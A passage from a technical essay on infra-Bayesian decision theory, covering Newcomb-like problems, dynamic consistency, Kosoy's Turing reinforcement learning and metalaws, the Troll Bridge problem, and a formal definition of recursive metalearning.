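Gelb's post, part five of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, gives a condition called pseudocausality that excludes such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy for which no worse policy differs only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. The transparent problem fails this condition because taking both boxes is such a worse policy. An agent that would take both never sees the first box full. By Gelb's theorem, if a problem is pseudocausal, any family of policies that is optimal under the infra-Bayesian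 hypothesis as γ approaches 1 is also optimal for the repeated problem. Newcomb's original problem, the blackmail problem and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal.

A little noise helps with the transparent version. Suppose Omega fills the first box 1 per cent of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. An agent that takes only the full box has a 1 per cent chance per round of contradicting Murphy's guess. Over 500 rounds, its chance of never doing so is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so Murphy can't safely keep making that guess. With enough rounds, taking only the full box becomes the agent's best policy.

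### Imperfect predictors and hidden coins

Kosoy treats an imperfect predictor as a perfect one with random noise added. In the repeated mugging, suppose noise reverses Murphy's guess 10 per cent of the time when Omega decides whether to give the prize, but Nirvana still depends on the original guess. Paying then guarantees ½ × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.40, and refusing guarantees ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent pays as long as the error rate is below 45 per cent. This also answers the worry that the agent will misjudge the value of real mistakes it observes, because it expects Nirvana only if it contradicts the original guess.

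Agents that randomise are harder to handle. If the agent in the original game could toss a coin hidden from Murphy, it could pay 75 per cent of the time and guarantee itself 0.7125, whatever Murphy guessed. Much of that figure comes from Nirvana payments that no real predictor makes. Kosoy and Appel therefore use deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where a hypothesis can specify whether the predictor sees the generator's output.

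Omega might instead predict the agent's probabilities, in which case a single action can't show that the prediction was wrong. Kosoy proposes testing the predictions statistically. In Newcomb's problem, an imaginary gambler loses $1 whenever the agent takes both boxes and wins 1/p − 1 dollars whenever it takes only one, where p is the probability Omega assigned to taking one. Each hypothesis in a family sets a different limit on the gambler's total winnings. If the agent always takes one box, the winnings pass every limit unless p approaches 1 fast enough.

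Kosoy only sketched this solution in a comment, and the test needs some repair. If an agent takes one box half the time and Omega correctly predicts p = ½, the gambler wins or loses $1 each round with equal probability. The gambler's total winnings then follow a random walk, which eventually passes any fixed limit, so even an accurate predictor would fail the test. Making the gambler stake only a fraction of a finite fund would probably fix this.

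### Does Nirvana change the problem?

Newcomb's problem already specifies that an agent gets nothing if it takes only the closed box after Omega predicted otherwise. A commenter objected to Kosoy that replacing this outcome with an infinite reward may therefore amount to solving a different problem. She replied that the agent should be judged by its behavior. In a repeated Newcomb problem, the agent learns to get the highest available reward, whatever its internal picture of the world. She also thinks it is a mistake to expect counterfactuals to have a meaning independent of the observer. For an outsider who knows that Omega is perfect, "Omega makes an error" has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined.

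The reply is convincing for perfect predictors. Their predictions never fail, so no observation contradicts the promise of Nirvana, and the real environment satisfies the hypothesis. The usual learning guarantee then applies to the real rewards. If Omega made a mistake that the hypothesis didn't allow for, the agent would receive nothing instead of Nirvana. The hypothesis would then be false, and its guarantee would no longer apply.

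Gelb's formal version avoids infinite rewards by ending any branch where the agent's action contradicts the guess and leaving that branch's probability out of the total. Losses range from 0 to 1, and Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss. A missing branch adds no loss, so contradictions never help Murphy. This is neater than using infinite rewards, but it still treats a contradiction as the best possible outcome for the agent.

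The construction itself doesn't justify maximin either. Kosoy acknowledged that an agent that assumes the best case, and expects an infinite penalty for contradicting a prediction, makes the same choice in Newcomb's problem as a maximin agent. She prefers maximin because best-case reasoning provides no comparable learning guarantees.

### Beliefs without a protected layer

Abram Demski raised a more general concern about agents that keep their beliefs in a protected layer, where the pursuit of utility can't interfere with them. Such an agent chooses actions to maximise utility but forms beliefs to maximise accuracy. Demski argued that this amounts to two agents with different goals, and he suspected that such a system could not tile, because the part that pursues utility might want to rewrite the part that pursues accuracy.

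Kosoy replied that her agents have no such separation, because their update depends on the utility function and, in a sense, on the policy. In the urn example, the value the agent keeps for the yellow balls depends on what yellow pays and on which bet the agent would have made, so changing the payoff changes the updated belief. Kosoy later admitted that she had been unsure of the right update when she replied, and gave an explicit definition of the update for fuzzy beliefs. This update assumes that the branches that did not occur contain the environment Murphy would choose against the agent's best policy, and finding that environment requires the utility function.

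Demski's conflict does arise for agents with credal sets. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that the best way to update under a worst-case criterion depends on the losses the agent faces. If the aim is instead to make the updated probabilities correct and as precise as possible, a generalised form of conditioning is always right for convex sets. A protected layer with this second aim would choose updates that the rest of the agent might want to override. Kosoy's update removes this conflict, but removing it does not prove that the agents tile. With this update, a successor with different goals also can't simply take over its parent's updated beliefs, because they already incorporate the parent's utility function.

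### Consistency and improvement

Another commenter asked Kosoy why an agent that has seen the outcome should defer to its earlier self. She answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. An earlier self that could enforce its opinions would make its successors act on them, and the result would be dynamic consistency. She added that regret bounds are evaluated from the perspective of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. This is a good reason for a designer to want consistency, but it assumes that the prior is the right standard.

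A consistent agent also keeps its mistakes, like the earlier bandit agent that gives no weight to the better arm. An agent can even be consistent without using what it observes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* shows that the rule with the best worst-case result is sometimes to ignore the information. In the urn example, the consistent agent bets on black whether or not it hears that the ball isn't yellow.

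Remembering the value of every branch that did not occur may also take a lot of computation. Kosoy suspects that in environments where the agent can always return to any state, a rule that depends only on the current state would lose very little. If so, a slightly inconsistent successor could still be worth building, because the computation it saved would outweigh the loss.

Dynamic consistency compares an agent before and after an observation, on the assumption that the earlier agent has already worked out the consequences of its beliefs. A self-improving agent expects its later self to have computed more, and may have good reason to trust that self's judgement over its own plan. Kosoy accepts that the agent's beliefs about the outside world could then change in ways the standard update does not allow. She addresses this by treating the results of computations as observations too, so that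 the standard update applies to the agent's beliefs about programs and the world together.

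## A fixed learner that runs programs

In 2019, Kosoy proposed a design in which an agent learns from computations the same way it learns from the world. A reinforcement learner can ask an attached computer to run any program for a limited time. She called the design Turing reinforcement learning, after the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The idea came out of a discussion with Demski about logic. Kosoy described it at the time as half-baked, and she had not worked out the details of the guarantees she expected.

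### The core and the envelope

The learning algorithm is the core and the computer is the envelope. In each round, the core can act on the world and send a request to the envelope, and it receives observations from both. The core treats the envelope as part of the environment, but its prior contains stronger beliefs about the envelope than about the rest.

The main belief is that the envelope gives consistent answers. If a program returned 1 on some input yesterday, it will return 1 on that input today. The designer can also build in some facts about what programs mean, such as that a program that runs another and flips its output will never return the same output as the other. Kosoy doubts that this can go as far as proving theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic, because the core must not take too much computation to run.

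Because hypotheses can be incomplete, a hypothesis can then refer to a program without predicting its output. For example, it might be that some physical process behaves exactly like program T, with what T does left open. Until the envelope returns T's output, Murphy may choose what that output is, and the core can decide whether it is worth finding out.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides in advance how to use the computing time. The earlier Bayesian agent with 20-bit hypotheses ran about a million programs for 1,000 steps each, whether or not they were relevant. With the same billion steps, a core could run ten promising programs for 100 million steps each, or save the time for later. Running a program is one of the core's actions, so it can learn when running one is useful. Kosoy expects this to give better regret bounds than ordinary reinforcement learning with the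 same resources.

Choosing programs also takes the place of rewriting code. Where a self-modifying agent would replace a slow program with a fast one, the core starts calling the fast one. If it finds a good planning program, it can follow that program's advice in almost every decision, and stop if the advice turns out to be bad. The system may come to think quite differently, but the core never changes, so it never has to approve a replacement for itself and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the system also can't repair a flaw in its core. If the core needs a second to choose each action, no program in the envelope can make the system react faster.

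Since everything depends on the core, the designer needs a reason to choose one core over another. Kosoy proposed proving a regret bound for the core, relative to some prior over incomplete hypotheses. The core starts with a small class of patterns it can handle unaided and uses them to find programs that capture more, so a bound for the core should imply a stronger guarantee for the whole system. She gave an example to support this expectation but did not prove it.

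### A slow program and its fast equivalent

The example involves two programs that compute the same function. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent receives one question a day and has a minute to answer 0 or 1. It earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for declining to answer, and it learns the right answer afterwards. Using the envelope during that minute subtracts 0.1 from what the agent earns, but using it during the rest of the day subtracts nothing.

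- P1 is 20 bits long and takes an hour to answer a question.
- P2 is 2,000 bits long and takes a second.

The right answer is always P1's output, which is also P2's output. Let H1 be the hypothesis that P1 gives the right answers, and H2 the hypothesis that P2 does. Both are true, but H1 guarantees only 0.5 a day because P1 doesn't finish in time, while H2 guarantees 0.9.

H1 is easier to learn from the world. If each day's answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong programs, the agent needs about 20 days to single out a 20-bit program and about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, to single out a 2,000-bit program.

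The agent can avoid most of this wait by using the envelope in its free time. Once it has learned H1, it makes up questions and compares P1's outputs with those of faster programs. At 23 comparisons a day, 2,000 comparisons take 87 days. By then the agent has learned hypothesis M, that P1 and P2 give the same outputs. H1 and M together imply H2, so from about day 107 the agent earns 0.9 a day. It has lost about 43 (107 × 0.4) compared with an agent that knew H2 from the start. It would have lost 800 if it had learned H2 directly from the world.

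This agent relies on evidence to decide whether to switch programs, whereas a proof-based agent would first have to prove the programs equivalent. If P2 were wrong on one question in a hundred, the chance that 2,000 random comparisons would all agree would be about two in a billion. But this evidence covers only the kinds of question the agent practised on, and real questions may be different.

These figures include the evidence the agent needs but not the work of finding the right programs. Testing a million 20-bit programs for an hour each would take more than a century, and no computer could test all 2²⁰⁰⁰ programs of 2,000 bits. The example therefore works only if the hypotheses have enough structure for the core to find good candidates without testing every program.

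Kosoy discussed this difficulty in a comment on Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). Even for ordinary Bayesian agents, she wrote, efficient algorithms with proven regret bounds were known only for limited classes of hypotheses, such as decision processes with few states. For some large classes, including all short programs with a fixed polynomial limit on running time, provably no such algorithm exists. She believed that some class in between is both small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful, because this would be the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning, but she could only speculate about what that class looks like.

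### Mathematical and physical samples

Kosoy suggested turning the example into a general requirement. Let M be a purely mathematical hypothesis, which concerns only the outputs of programs, and let H be any hypothesis about the world. The agent should learn to exploit "H and M" once it has

1. enough mathematical samples, which are results of computations, relative to the complexity of M;
2. enough physical samples, which are observations of the world, relative to the complexity of H.

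The lower a hypothesis's prior probability, the more complex it is. In the example, the requirement is 2,000 comparisons for M and 20 days for H1.

The usual regret bounds don't provide this. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that in infra-Bayesian learning the most useful hypothesis ends up with all the weight, whereas a logical inductor learns every partial model that applies. H1 guarantees only 0.5 a day, and M guarantees no more than that because it includes nothing about the right answers. To get 0.9, the agent needs a prior that includes the combination of the two as a separate hypothesis. If the prior treats H1 and M as independent, the combination has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰²⁰. By the same rough count as before, a bound that required physical samples for all of this complexity would allow the agent about 2,020 days to learn the combination, no better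 than learning H2 directly.

Kosoy's requirement separates the two resource demands, so the agent can use computing time for M. She wrote that one could "plausibly" make the requirement rigorous, so it is a goal for a future theorem.

### Metalaws

In her later work on metacognitive agents, Kosoy formally defined joint hypotheses about programs and the world. Let Γ be a set of tables that each assign an output to every program. Only one table, τ*, is correct. The others describe ways mathematics could be, as far as the agent knows, including some in which a program that multiplies 7 by 8 returns 54. The definition of Γ may exclude some inconsistent tables, but its conditions must be weak enough to keep learning tractable, so they can't single out τ*.

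A law is a general form of incomplete hypothesis that assigns to each policy a credal set over complete histories. A metalaw Λ assigns to each policy a credal set over tables and histories together:

Λ(π) = a credal set over pairs (τ, h), with τ in Γ and h a history

Here h records the agent's exchanges with both the world and the envelope. The hypothesis M from the example allows only tables in which P1 and P2 have the same outputs, and it does not constrain the world. H1 requires each right answer in h to match the entry for P1 in τ. Under both M and H1, the envelope's replies must also match τ.

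One way to try to avoid tables is to treat the core and envelope as a single agent and judge it by an ordinary law about the outside world. Kosoy considers two ways of deriving such a law from a metalaw.

The first is to forget the program outputs and the exchanges with the envelope. H2 is then reduced to the claim that each right answer is 0 or 1, in an unspecified pattern. An agent that always declines to answer meets the guarantee of 0.5. The new law is typically at least as easy to learn as the metalaw, but it requires much less of the agent, because policies that use the envelope can guarantee more than 0.5.

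The second is to assume that the agent knows every program output. Formally, one keeps the distributions in the credal set that give τ* the highest probability, then conditions them on τ*. The agent then knows the right answers in advance, so it should earn 1 a day by answering correctly without paying to run P2. An agent would have to know the outputs of programs it could never finish running to meet this standard for every such hypothesis. Kosoy says that requiring this leads to agents like AIXI. The assumption also makes H1 and H2 the same law, because P1 and P2 have the same outputs in τ*, which removes the difference the agent was supposed to discover.

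| How the standard treats program outputs | Reward per day required by H2 |
|---|---|
| Forgets them | 0.5 |
| Lets the agent learn them by running programs (the metalaw) | 0.9 |
| Assumes the agent knows them | 1 |

Under the metalaw, the agent need not know what P2 will output, but it must run P2 when doing so would be worthwhile. Kosoy concludes that regret bounds for metalaws are still feasible and describe more powerful agents than ordinary infra-Bayesian bounds do, at least with the usual kinds of hypothesis. Her argument is brief and does not include a learning algorithm. She adds that her fuzzy beliefs could in principle express the same requirement in the form of an ordinary law, but the law would be so peculiar that nobody would be likely to think of it without starting from metacognitive agents.

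### Does the learner need logic?

Demski agreed that Turing reinforcement learning captured part of what he wanted, but he thought a theory of rational agents should also explain logical reasoning. Agents want reward, he argued, but it is useful to judge their hypotheses by predictive accuracy as well, because predictions give them much more feedback. Logic could help in a similar way. An agent might make up mathematical puzzles and keep the methods of reasoning that solve them. If an agent plays chess well soon after learning the rules, Demski would suspect that it had learned from hypothetical games.

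Kosoy prefers to say what an algorithm should achieve before asking how it works. A regret bound refers only to utility. Prediction is involved because she proves such bounds with Thompson sampling, which relies on hypotheses that make predictions. She knew of no natural model that connects logic to good performance in this way, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She also wanted a precise statement of the advantage the puzzles bring. The example with P1 and P2 gives one. The agent benefits from reasoning before it observes, and it does so by comparing outputs, without formal proof.

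They also discussed programs that take too long to run. An agent might want logic so that it can prove theorems about such programs, but Kosoy didn't believe this would lead to anything tractable that a simpler approach couldn't provide. Demski replied that he had a different use in mind, in which the agent tests methods of reasoning on programs it can run and then applies them to harder cases. Suppose P1 takes an hour on short questions and a century on long ones. If P2 agrees with P1 on all the short questions, the agent has some reason to trust P2 on the long ones. Kosoy accepted this idea but saw no need for formal logic in it. The agent can't use the envelope to check P2's answers to long questions, but it can check them against what it observes when such questions come up in the world.

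Another of Demski's reasons for studying logic was that a single game between agents who know each other's source code can resemble a repeated game. Kosoy said she would study this with a population of learning agents, paired for one game at a time and shown each other's code. She also described a game between programs that has a similar resemblance but doesn't require them to prove anything. Each player submits a program that receives the other's code and must always have a current answer. After each step, the game ends with a small probability. When it ends, the programs' current answers become the players' moves.

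In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can begin with "cooperate", simulate the other program and copy its answers as they appear. With the payoffs used earlier, two such programs get 3 each. Suppose the game ends with probability 1 per cent at each step, and copying takes ten steps. Against a copying program, one that always defects gets 5 if the game ends within those ten steps (a probability of about 10 per cent) and 1 otherwise. Its average is about 1.4, so it would do better by copying. Kosoy stated that copying is a Nash equilibrium if the probability of ending is low enough. Her sketch leaves out the time that simulation takes, and if the delay grew during the game, a program could gain by defecting late.

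### Changing one's mind without new observations

Demski also objected that Turing reinforcement learning still uses the infra-Bayesian update rule. He thinks that a change in belief can be rational even if no Bayesian update on evidence explains it. For example, someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a different and firmer view, without having learned anything they could point to.

Kosoy answered that it does so only if one counts the computations as evidence. Suppose the agent receives a question in the evening, runs P1 overnight and is confident of the answer in the morning. An observer who sees only the agent's interactions with the outside world would see its beliefs change for no apparent reason, but the agent treated the output of P1 as an observation like any other.

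Demski agreed that one can describe such changes this way, but he would prefer a theory that covers rational changes of belief without specifying the hidden evidence. He also suspected that modelling a reasoner from outside could take much more computation than reasoning as it does. Kosoy was fairly sure that her framework can represent any such reasoner, because a hypothesis can consist entirely of the rule "trust the output of this program". She acknowledged that using only such hypotheses would make learning slow and resource-intensive, and proposed combining opaque programs with hypotheses whose structure the core can use.

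Demski argues for logic partly on the grounds that bettors can exploit an agent whose beliefs violate it. Kosoy asked why this should matter if the agent's environment doesn't offer those bets. In her view, the standards for beliefs should follow from the standards for action. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but pointed out that arguments from exploitability have often led to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

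### Troll Bridge

Demski's most specific objection uses a decision problem from his post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay where it is and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent is certain of everything its logic proves, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action with probability zero is undefined, so the agent has a special rule that makes it cross if it ever gives crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

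1. Suppose that my logic proves φ and that I cross.
2. Since I am certain of φ, I can't have crossed for the sake of expected utility, because staying is worth 0.
3. So I crossed because of the special rule, and the troll blew up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if my logic proves φ, then φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic then proves φ. The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross, although it could have crossed safely and earned 10 points. It would refuse even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. A version of the agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then stop once it finds the proof.

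A reinforcement learner that doesn't use logic can't make this mistake. If the troll punishes exploratory crossings, a learner that starts out pessimistic may never discover that crossing is good, but one that starts out optimistic crosses every time and keeps its reward. Demski therefore doesn't count this as a case of the problem, which concerns agents that refuse to cross whatever their prior. A harsher troll could punish every crossing by an agent with no record of earlier successes, but then no agent could build up such a record, so refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

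In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argued that solving Troll Bridge in a meaningful way requires an agent that respects logic, meaning that it is certain of whatever it can prove, at least within some limit on proof length. Infra-Bayesian agents don't do this, and he saw no clear way to make them do so. Kosoy asked for a scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent fails for this reason. Demski had none, and he said he didn't want to claim that an agent that doesn't respect logic is defective. He found it quite plausible that such agents handle Troll Bridge well by discarding the hypotheses that do badly. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be.

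So Troll Bridge gives no reason to think that Kosoy's agents fail the regret test, and if anything it counts against giving proofs too much authority. Demski expects a highly capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, and he still wants an explanation of how that reasoning avoids the problem. In Turing reinforcement learning, the reasoning would probably happen in a program the core has chosen to run. Such a program might find the proof and advise against crossing. The core could cross anyway, earn 10 and give the program's advice less weight in future, but only if its own prior made crossing seem worth trying. A regret bound for the core limits how much reward it can lose to bad advice in the long run. The bound reveals little about how the advising programs reason, although they would do most of the reasoning in a system that had improved itself this way.

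## Learning that improves later learning

Once the agent in the question-answering example has learned that P1 and P2 have the same outputs, it earns more every day. But if it needs a fast equivalent for a third program, it starts from the same prior and needs about as many comparisons as before. It has improved its answers but not its ability to learn, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that each step of recursive self-improvement will bring exponentially more improvements than the last.

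Kosoy formalized this idea for metacognitive agents and calls the result recursive metalearning. She presented it in a 2023 talk and later in a short post. It defines what an agent would have to achieve, but includes no algorithm for achieving it and no proof that any agent does.

### From a fact to a prior over further facts

The definition starts with a set of programs and a set of possible outputs. The programs may be strings for a universal Turing machine or terms in a more structured language. In the simplest case, each program outputs a single bit. As with metalaws, Γ is the set of possible tables of program outputs, which Kosoy calls "weakly consistent", and τ* is the correct table.

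The agent learns a class of hypotheses about programs. Each hypothesis H is a credal set over Γ and has a complexity C(H). A refinement of H is a hypothesis that allows only some of the distributions that H allows. Kosoy associates each H with a prior over its refinements, which represents where an agent that has learned H should look next.

Suppose the agent works with a large library of programs, and H is the hypothesis that each program is equivalent to some chain of operations drawn from a set of ten basic ones, with repetitions allowed. H alone guarantees very little, because a long enough chain might produce almost any outputs. But the associated prior can favour short chains. A refinement of H might be that a certain program is equivalent to a particular chain of 30 operations. Choosing one of ten operations takes about 3.3 bits, so specifying the refinement takes about 100 bits under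 this prior. In the agent's original language, which has no names for the ten operations, specifying the same fact might take 2,000 bits. By the rough count used earlier, the agent would need about 100 comparisons to learn it with the new prior, instead of 2,000.

One can express such a prior as a single credal set. A quasi-Bayesian agent maximises a weighted sum of worst cases, one for each refinement. This sum equals the worst case over all the weighted averages that take one distribution from each refinement. If the prior gives weight ½ to "q outputs 1" and weight ½ to a hypothesis that leaves q open, these averages are exactly the distributions that give q = 1 a probability of at least ½. The claim that this prior is a good guide is therefore the same kind of belief as the agent's other hypotheses, and the agent can learn it in the same way.

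### Trusting a belief before computing it

The agent may not know what the prior is, because computing it may take a long time. Kosoy therefore requires a symbolic representation of the prior, a function s that maps each table τ to the belief the symbol would denote if τ were correct. It maps the correct table τ* to the intended belief. For example, the symbol could be a program whose output has the form of a belief in every table. The agent can refer to this program by its code without having run it.

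From a symbol s that denotes a belief, Kosoy constructs what she calls its intrinsic version, which means "the belief that s denotes is true" to the agent, without committing it to any particular content. A parent that trusts its successor needs a belief of this form because it has to rely on conclusions it can't yet write down. Löb's theorem kept the proof-based parent from proving that such trust is justified, but in Kosoy's framework, trust in a program's output is a hypothesis that the agent learns from evidence.

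The difficulty is circularity. The agent's belief about programs determines what it thinks the symbol denotes, and what the symbol denotes determines what the agent should believe about programs. A suitable belief has to remain acceptable after going round this loop. Kosoy defines a map F from distributions over tables to credal sets and takes its fixed points, meaning the distributions θ that belong to F(θ). The following formula for F is a reconstruction from the properties she states, written for finitely many tables:

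F(θ) = all sums of θ(τ) × θ′(τ) over the tables τ, where each θ′(τ) is a distribution in s(τ)

In other words, one draws a table from θ, finds the belief that the symbol denotes under that table, picks a distribution from that belief, and averages the results.

Kakutani's theorem ensures that a fixed point exists. It applies to a map that assigns to each point of a compact convex set, such as the set of distributions over Γ, a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the map's graph is closed, some point belongs to its own subset. The theorem covers maps that would otherwise jump over their fixed point, as the contrary agent's response did when it went from 1 to 0 at ½. If the map assigns the whole interval [0, 1] to the point ½, its graph is closed and ½ is a fixed point.

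Kosoy also states that the set of fixed points is closed and convex, so it is itself a credal set. This supports the averaging formula, because many maps that satisfy Kakutani's conditions have a set of fixed points that isn't convex. For instance, the map that sends x to x² has only 0 and 1 as fixed points. With averaging, a mixture of two distributions maps to the same mixture of their credal sets, so any mixture of two fixed points is also a fixed point.

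### A case with two programs

Let p and q be programs that each output a bit. If p = 1, the symbol denotes the belief "q = 1"; if p = 0, it rules nothing out. There are four tables, one for each pair of outputs.

Suppose θ gives p = 1 a probability of 0.3. The average then puts a weight of 0.3 on distributions that are certain of q = 1, and a weight of 0.7 on distributions of any kind. F(θ) therefore contains every distribution that gives q = 1 a probability of at least 0.3, and θ is a fixed point if it does so itself. In general, the fixed points are the distributions with

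P(q = 1) ≥ P(p = 1)

This is weaker than "p = 1 implies q = 1", which would require the pair p = 1, q = 0 to have probability zero. For example, a distribution that gives probability ½ to p = 1, q = 0 and ½ to p = 0, q = 1 is a fixed point, because both probabilities in the inequality are ½, but the implication is false in the first of these tables.

The difference disappears for distributions that are certain of one table. If θ is certain of τ, then F(θ) is s(τ), so θ is a fixed point exactly when it belongs to the belief that the symbol denotes under τ. For the correct table τ*, the intrinsic version therefore allows certainty in τ* if and only if the denoted belief does. The intrinsic version is weaker only because it also allows mixtures of tables that would each fail on their own.

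These mixtures can affect what the agent does. Suppose it runs p and gets 0.6 if the output is 0. If the output is 1, it can either decline to bet and get 0.5, or bet that q = 1 and get 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the implication, betting guarantees 0.6, since the worst case is p = 0, and declining guarantees 0.5, so a maximin agent bets. Under the intrinsic version, Murphy can choose the half-and-half distribution above, which reduces the value of betting to ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. Declining still guarantees 0.5, so the agent declines.

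A stricter construction would keep a table only if it satisfies the belief that the symbol denotes under that table. Here, that leaves three of the four tables, and their mixtures are exactly the distributions that satisfy the implication. A logic that Kosoy has sketched for credal sets gives the same set. In that logic, "A or B" stands for all the mixtures of distributions from A and from B, and the implication is "p = 0 or q = 1".

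However, the stricter construction fails when a symbol contradicts itself. Suppose a symbol denotes "q = 0" under tables where q = 1, and "q = 1" under tables where q = 0. No table satisfies the belief it produces, so every table is ruled out. With averaging, a probability x for q = 1 becomes 1 − x, and the fixed point is x = ½. The intrinsic version is therefore weaker, but a belief always exists, even if the symbol refers to itself.

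### Metahypotheses and the two conditions

Each hypothesis H has an associated metahypothesis, written here as meta(H). It is the intrinsic version of the belief expressed by the prior over refinements of H. (This is again a reconstruction.) In the library example, H concerns chains of operations, and meta(H) is roughly the belief that the prior favouring short chains, whatever it turns out to be, is a good guide to the library's programs.

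An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

1. It satisfies a "good enough" regret bound for the class of hypotheses. The bound for each H may depend on C(H).
2. For every H in the class, meta(H) is also in the class, and C(meta(H)) ≤ f(C(H)), where f is a function that grows slowly enough, such as a polynomial.

The regret bound ensures that the agent learns H if H is true. The same bound applies to meta(H) by the second condition, so if meta(H) is true, the agent also learns to act nearly as well as the best policy under the associated prior. Kosoy describes the aim as learning to exploit H for subsequent learning, which she formalises as optimisation under this prior.

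Suppose that H has a complexity of 20, that f squares its input, and that an agent needs about as many comparisons as a hypothesis has bits. Learning meta(H) then takes at most 400 comparisons. If each program in the library takes 100 more under the new prior, ten programs take at most 1,400 in total, and a single program takes at most 500. An agent that knew H but kept searching with its original prior would need about 2,000 comparisons for one program and 20,000 for ten. If f instead raised its input to the fourth power, the bound for learning meta(H) would be 160,000 comparisons, which is more than the new prior would save over ten programs.

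Kosoy does not specify which regret bounds are good enough, but her related proposal for agents that experiment on a simulated computer before they act gives some indication. In that proposal, the bound for a hypothesis should depend on the length of its description and on the computing resources that the hypothesis implies are needed for its most important tests. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt, because a hypothesis about such a program either sets a false time limit for running it or sets none, in which case no amount of resources is guaranteed to be enough to learn it.

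The agent in that proposal must also choose its tests at random. If it compared P1 and P2 on a predictable list of questions, Murphy could let them agree on those questions and differ on all others.

The second condition seems achievable because meta(H) refers to the prior by a symbol instead of spelling it out. Its description could consist of a program that outputs the prior, plus a fixed instruction to trust the result. But the description's length depends on the language the agent uses to describe its hypotheses. For her logic of credal sets, Kosoy recommends measuring complexity in a language that can abbreviate repeated terms, because removing the abbreviations can make a description exponentially longer. If each of 30 terms consists of two copies of the one before, the abbreviated description has about 30 lines, while the full version contains the first term about a billion times.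 She did not propose this logic specifically for metalearning, and she warned that its definitions might contain gaps.

### Where the recursion comes from

Since meta(H) belongs to the class, it has its own prior over refinements and its own metahypothesis, meta(meta(H)), which is also in the class. An agent that satisfies the definition can therefore learn a fact, learn to use it in further learning, learn to use that ability, and so on, with no final level.

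The bounds may become very weak after a few levels. If f squares its input, a hypothesis of complexity 20 has a metahypothesis of complexity up to 400, and the next two levels may reach 160,000 and 25.6 billion. If f only adds 20 each time, the same levels reach at most 40, 60 and 80. Both functions are polynomials, so both satisfy the condition as Kosoy states it, but only the second keeps the bounds manageable over many levels.

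Recursive self-improvement usually involves a different sequence, in which each discovery makes later ones easier. Suppose the agent has found the chain of 30 operations and now considers the hypothesis K that this chain is a useful eleventh operation. Since K includes the chain, K's complexity in the original language is at least about 2,000, and the second condition only limits meta(K) to 2,000², or four million. The prior associated with H made the chain easy to find, but that doesn't mean it makes meta(K) easy to learn. For the gains to build on each other, that prior would also have to give reasonable weight to the combination of K and meta(K), which the two conditions don't require.

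### What the definition leaves out

Recursive metalearning keeps the fixed core of Turing reinforcement learning, so it covers only part of what people mean by self-improvement and has no way to replace a core that is slow or has a poor regret bound.

Kosoy's definition also does not require improvement to be fast. The second condition limits how difficult it is to learn to exploit a fact, but does not require any particular gain from doing so, so an agent could satisfy the definition while its improvements kept shrinking. The exponential growth in LessWrong's description would need a further assumption about how much easier each discovery makes the next.

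An agent could even satisfy the definition without improving at all. H counts as a refinement of itself, so one could choose the prior that gives all its weight to H. The symbol for this prior would denote H under every table. F would then map every distribution to H, the fixed points would be exactly the distributions in H, and meta(H) would equal H. The second condition would hold trivially, and any agent with a good enough regret bound would count as recursively metalearning. Kosoy's definition is explicitly relative to the choices it involves, so this is not an error. But the definition has substance only if the priors over refinements are good, and it includes no standard for judging them.

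The hardest problem may be finding a suitable class of hypotheses. Efficient learning is easier with a small class that has a simple structure, but the second condition requires the class to contain the metahypothesis of each of its members. A metahypothesis can refer to the output of an arbitrary program, and its fixed points may have no simple description even if H does. Kosoy has not published an example of a rich class that meets both requirements.

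Kosoy's later published work has concentrated on the regret bounds. She released video lectures on her research agenda in October 2024, and announced papers on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025 and on ambiguous online learning in June 2025. The April paper, written with Appel, contains the general bounds for credal sets described earlier. The first condition requires results of this kind, but those bounds concern how many observations an agent needs. A metacognitive agent must also learn with limited computation. Kosoy has also used metahypotheses, in the broader sense of hypotheses about programs, in a sketch of how agents might deal with traps.

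### Whether there is always more to learn

An agent can keep improving its learning only if it still has something to learn. Mathematics seems to offer an unlimited supply, since people keep finding new structure however much they know. Kosoy notes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the fact that no program can decide which programs halt support this impression, but they show only that some facts will always be missing, and a missing fact need not be part of any interesting pattern. She has therefore proposed a way to state as a theorem that mathematics always has more structure to find.

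The proposal starts with a natural class of hypotheses about mathematics. Her example is tree automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states that read branching expressions such as programs. A hypothesis is true if its credal set contains some distribution from which the correct table τ* looks like a random sample. She suggests making "looks like" precise with a version of Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition under which a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind. Her version would use only tests that run with limited computing resources.

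She first considers the requirement that every true hypothesis has a true refinement containing at least one more bit of information. Mathematics meets it, because no computable hypothesis fully describes τ*. But one can always construct the refinement by adding a single fact, such as the output of one more program, so an agent could go on memorising facts forever without finding any structure.

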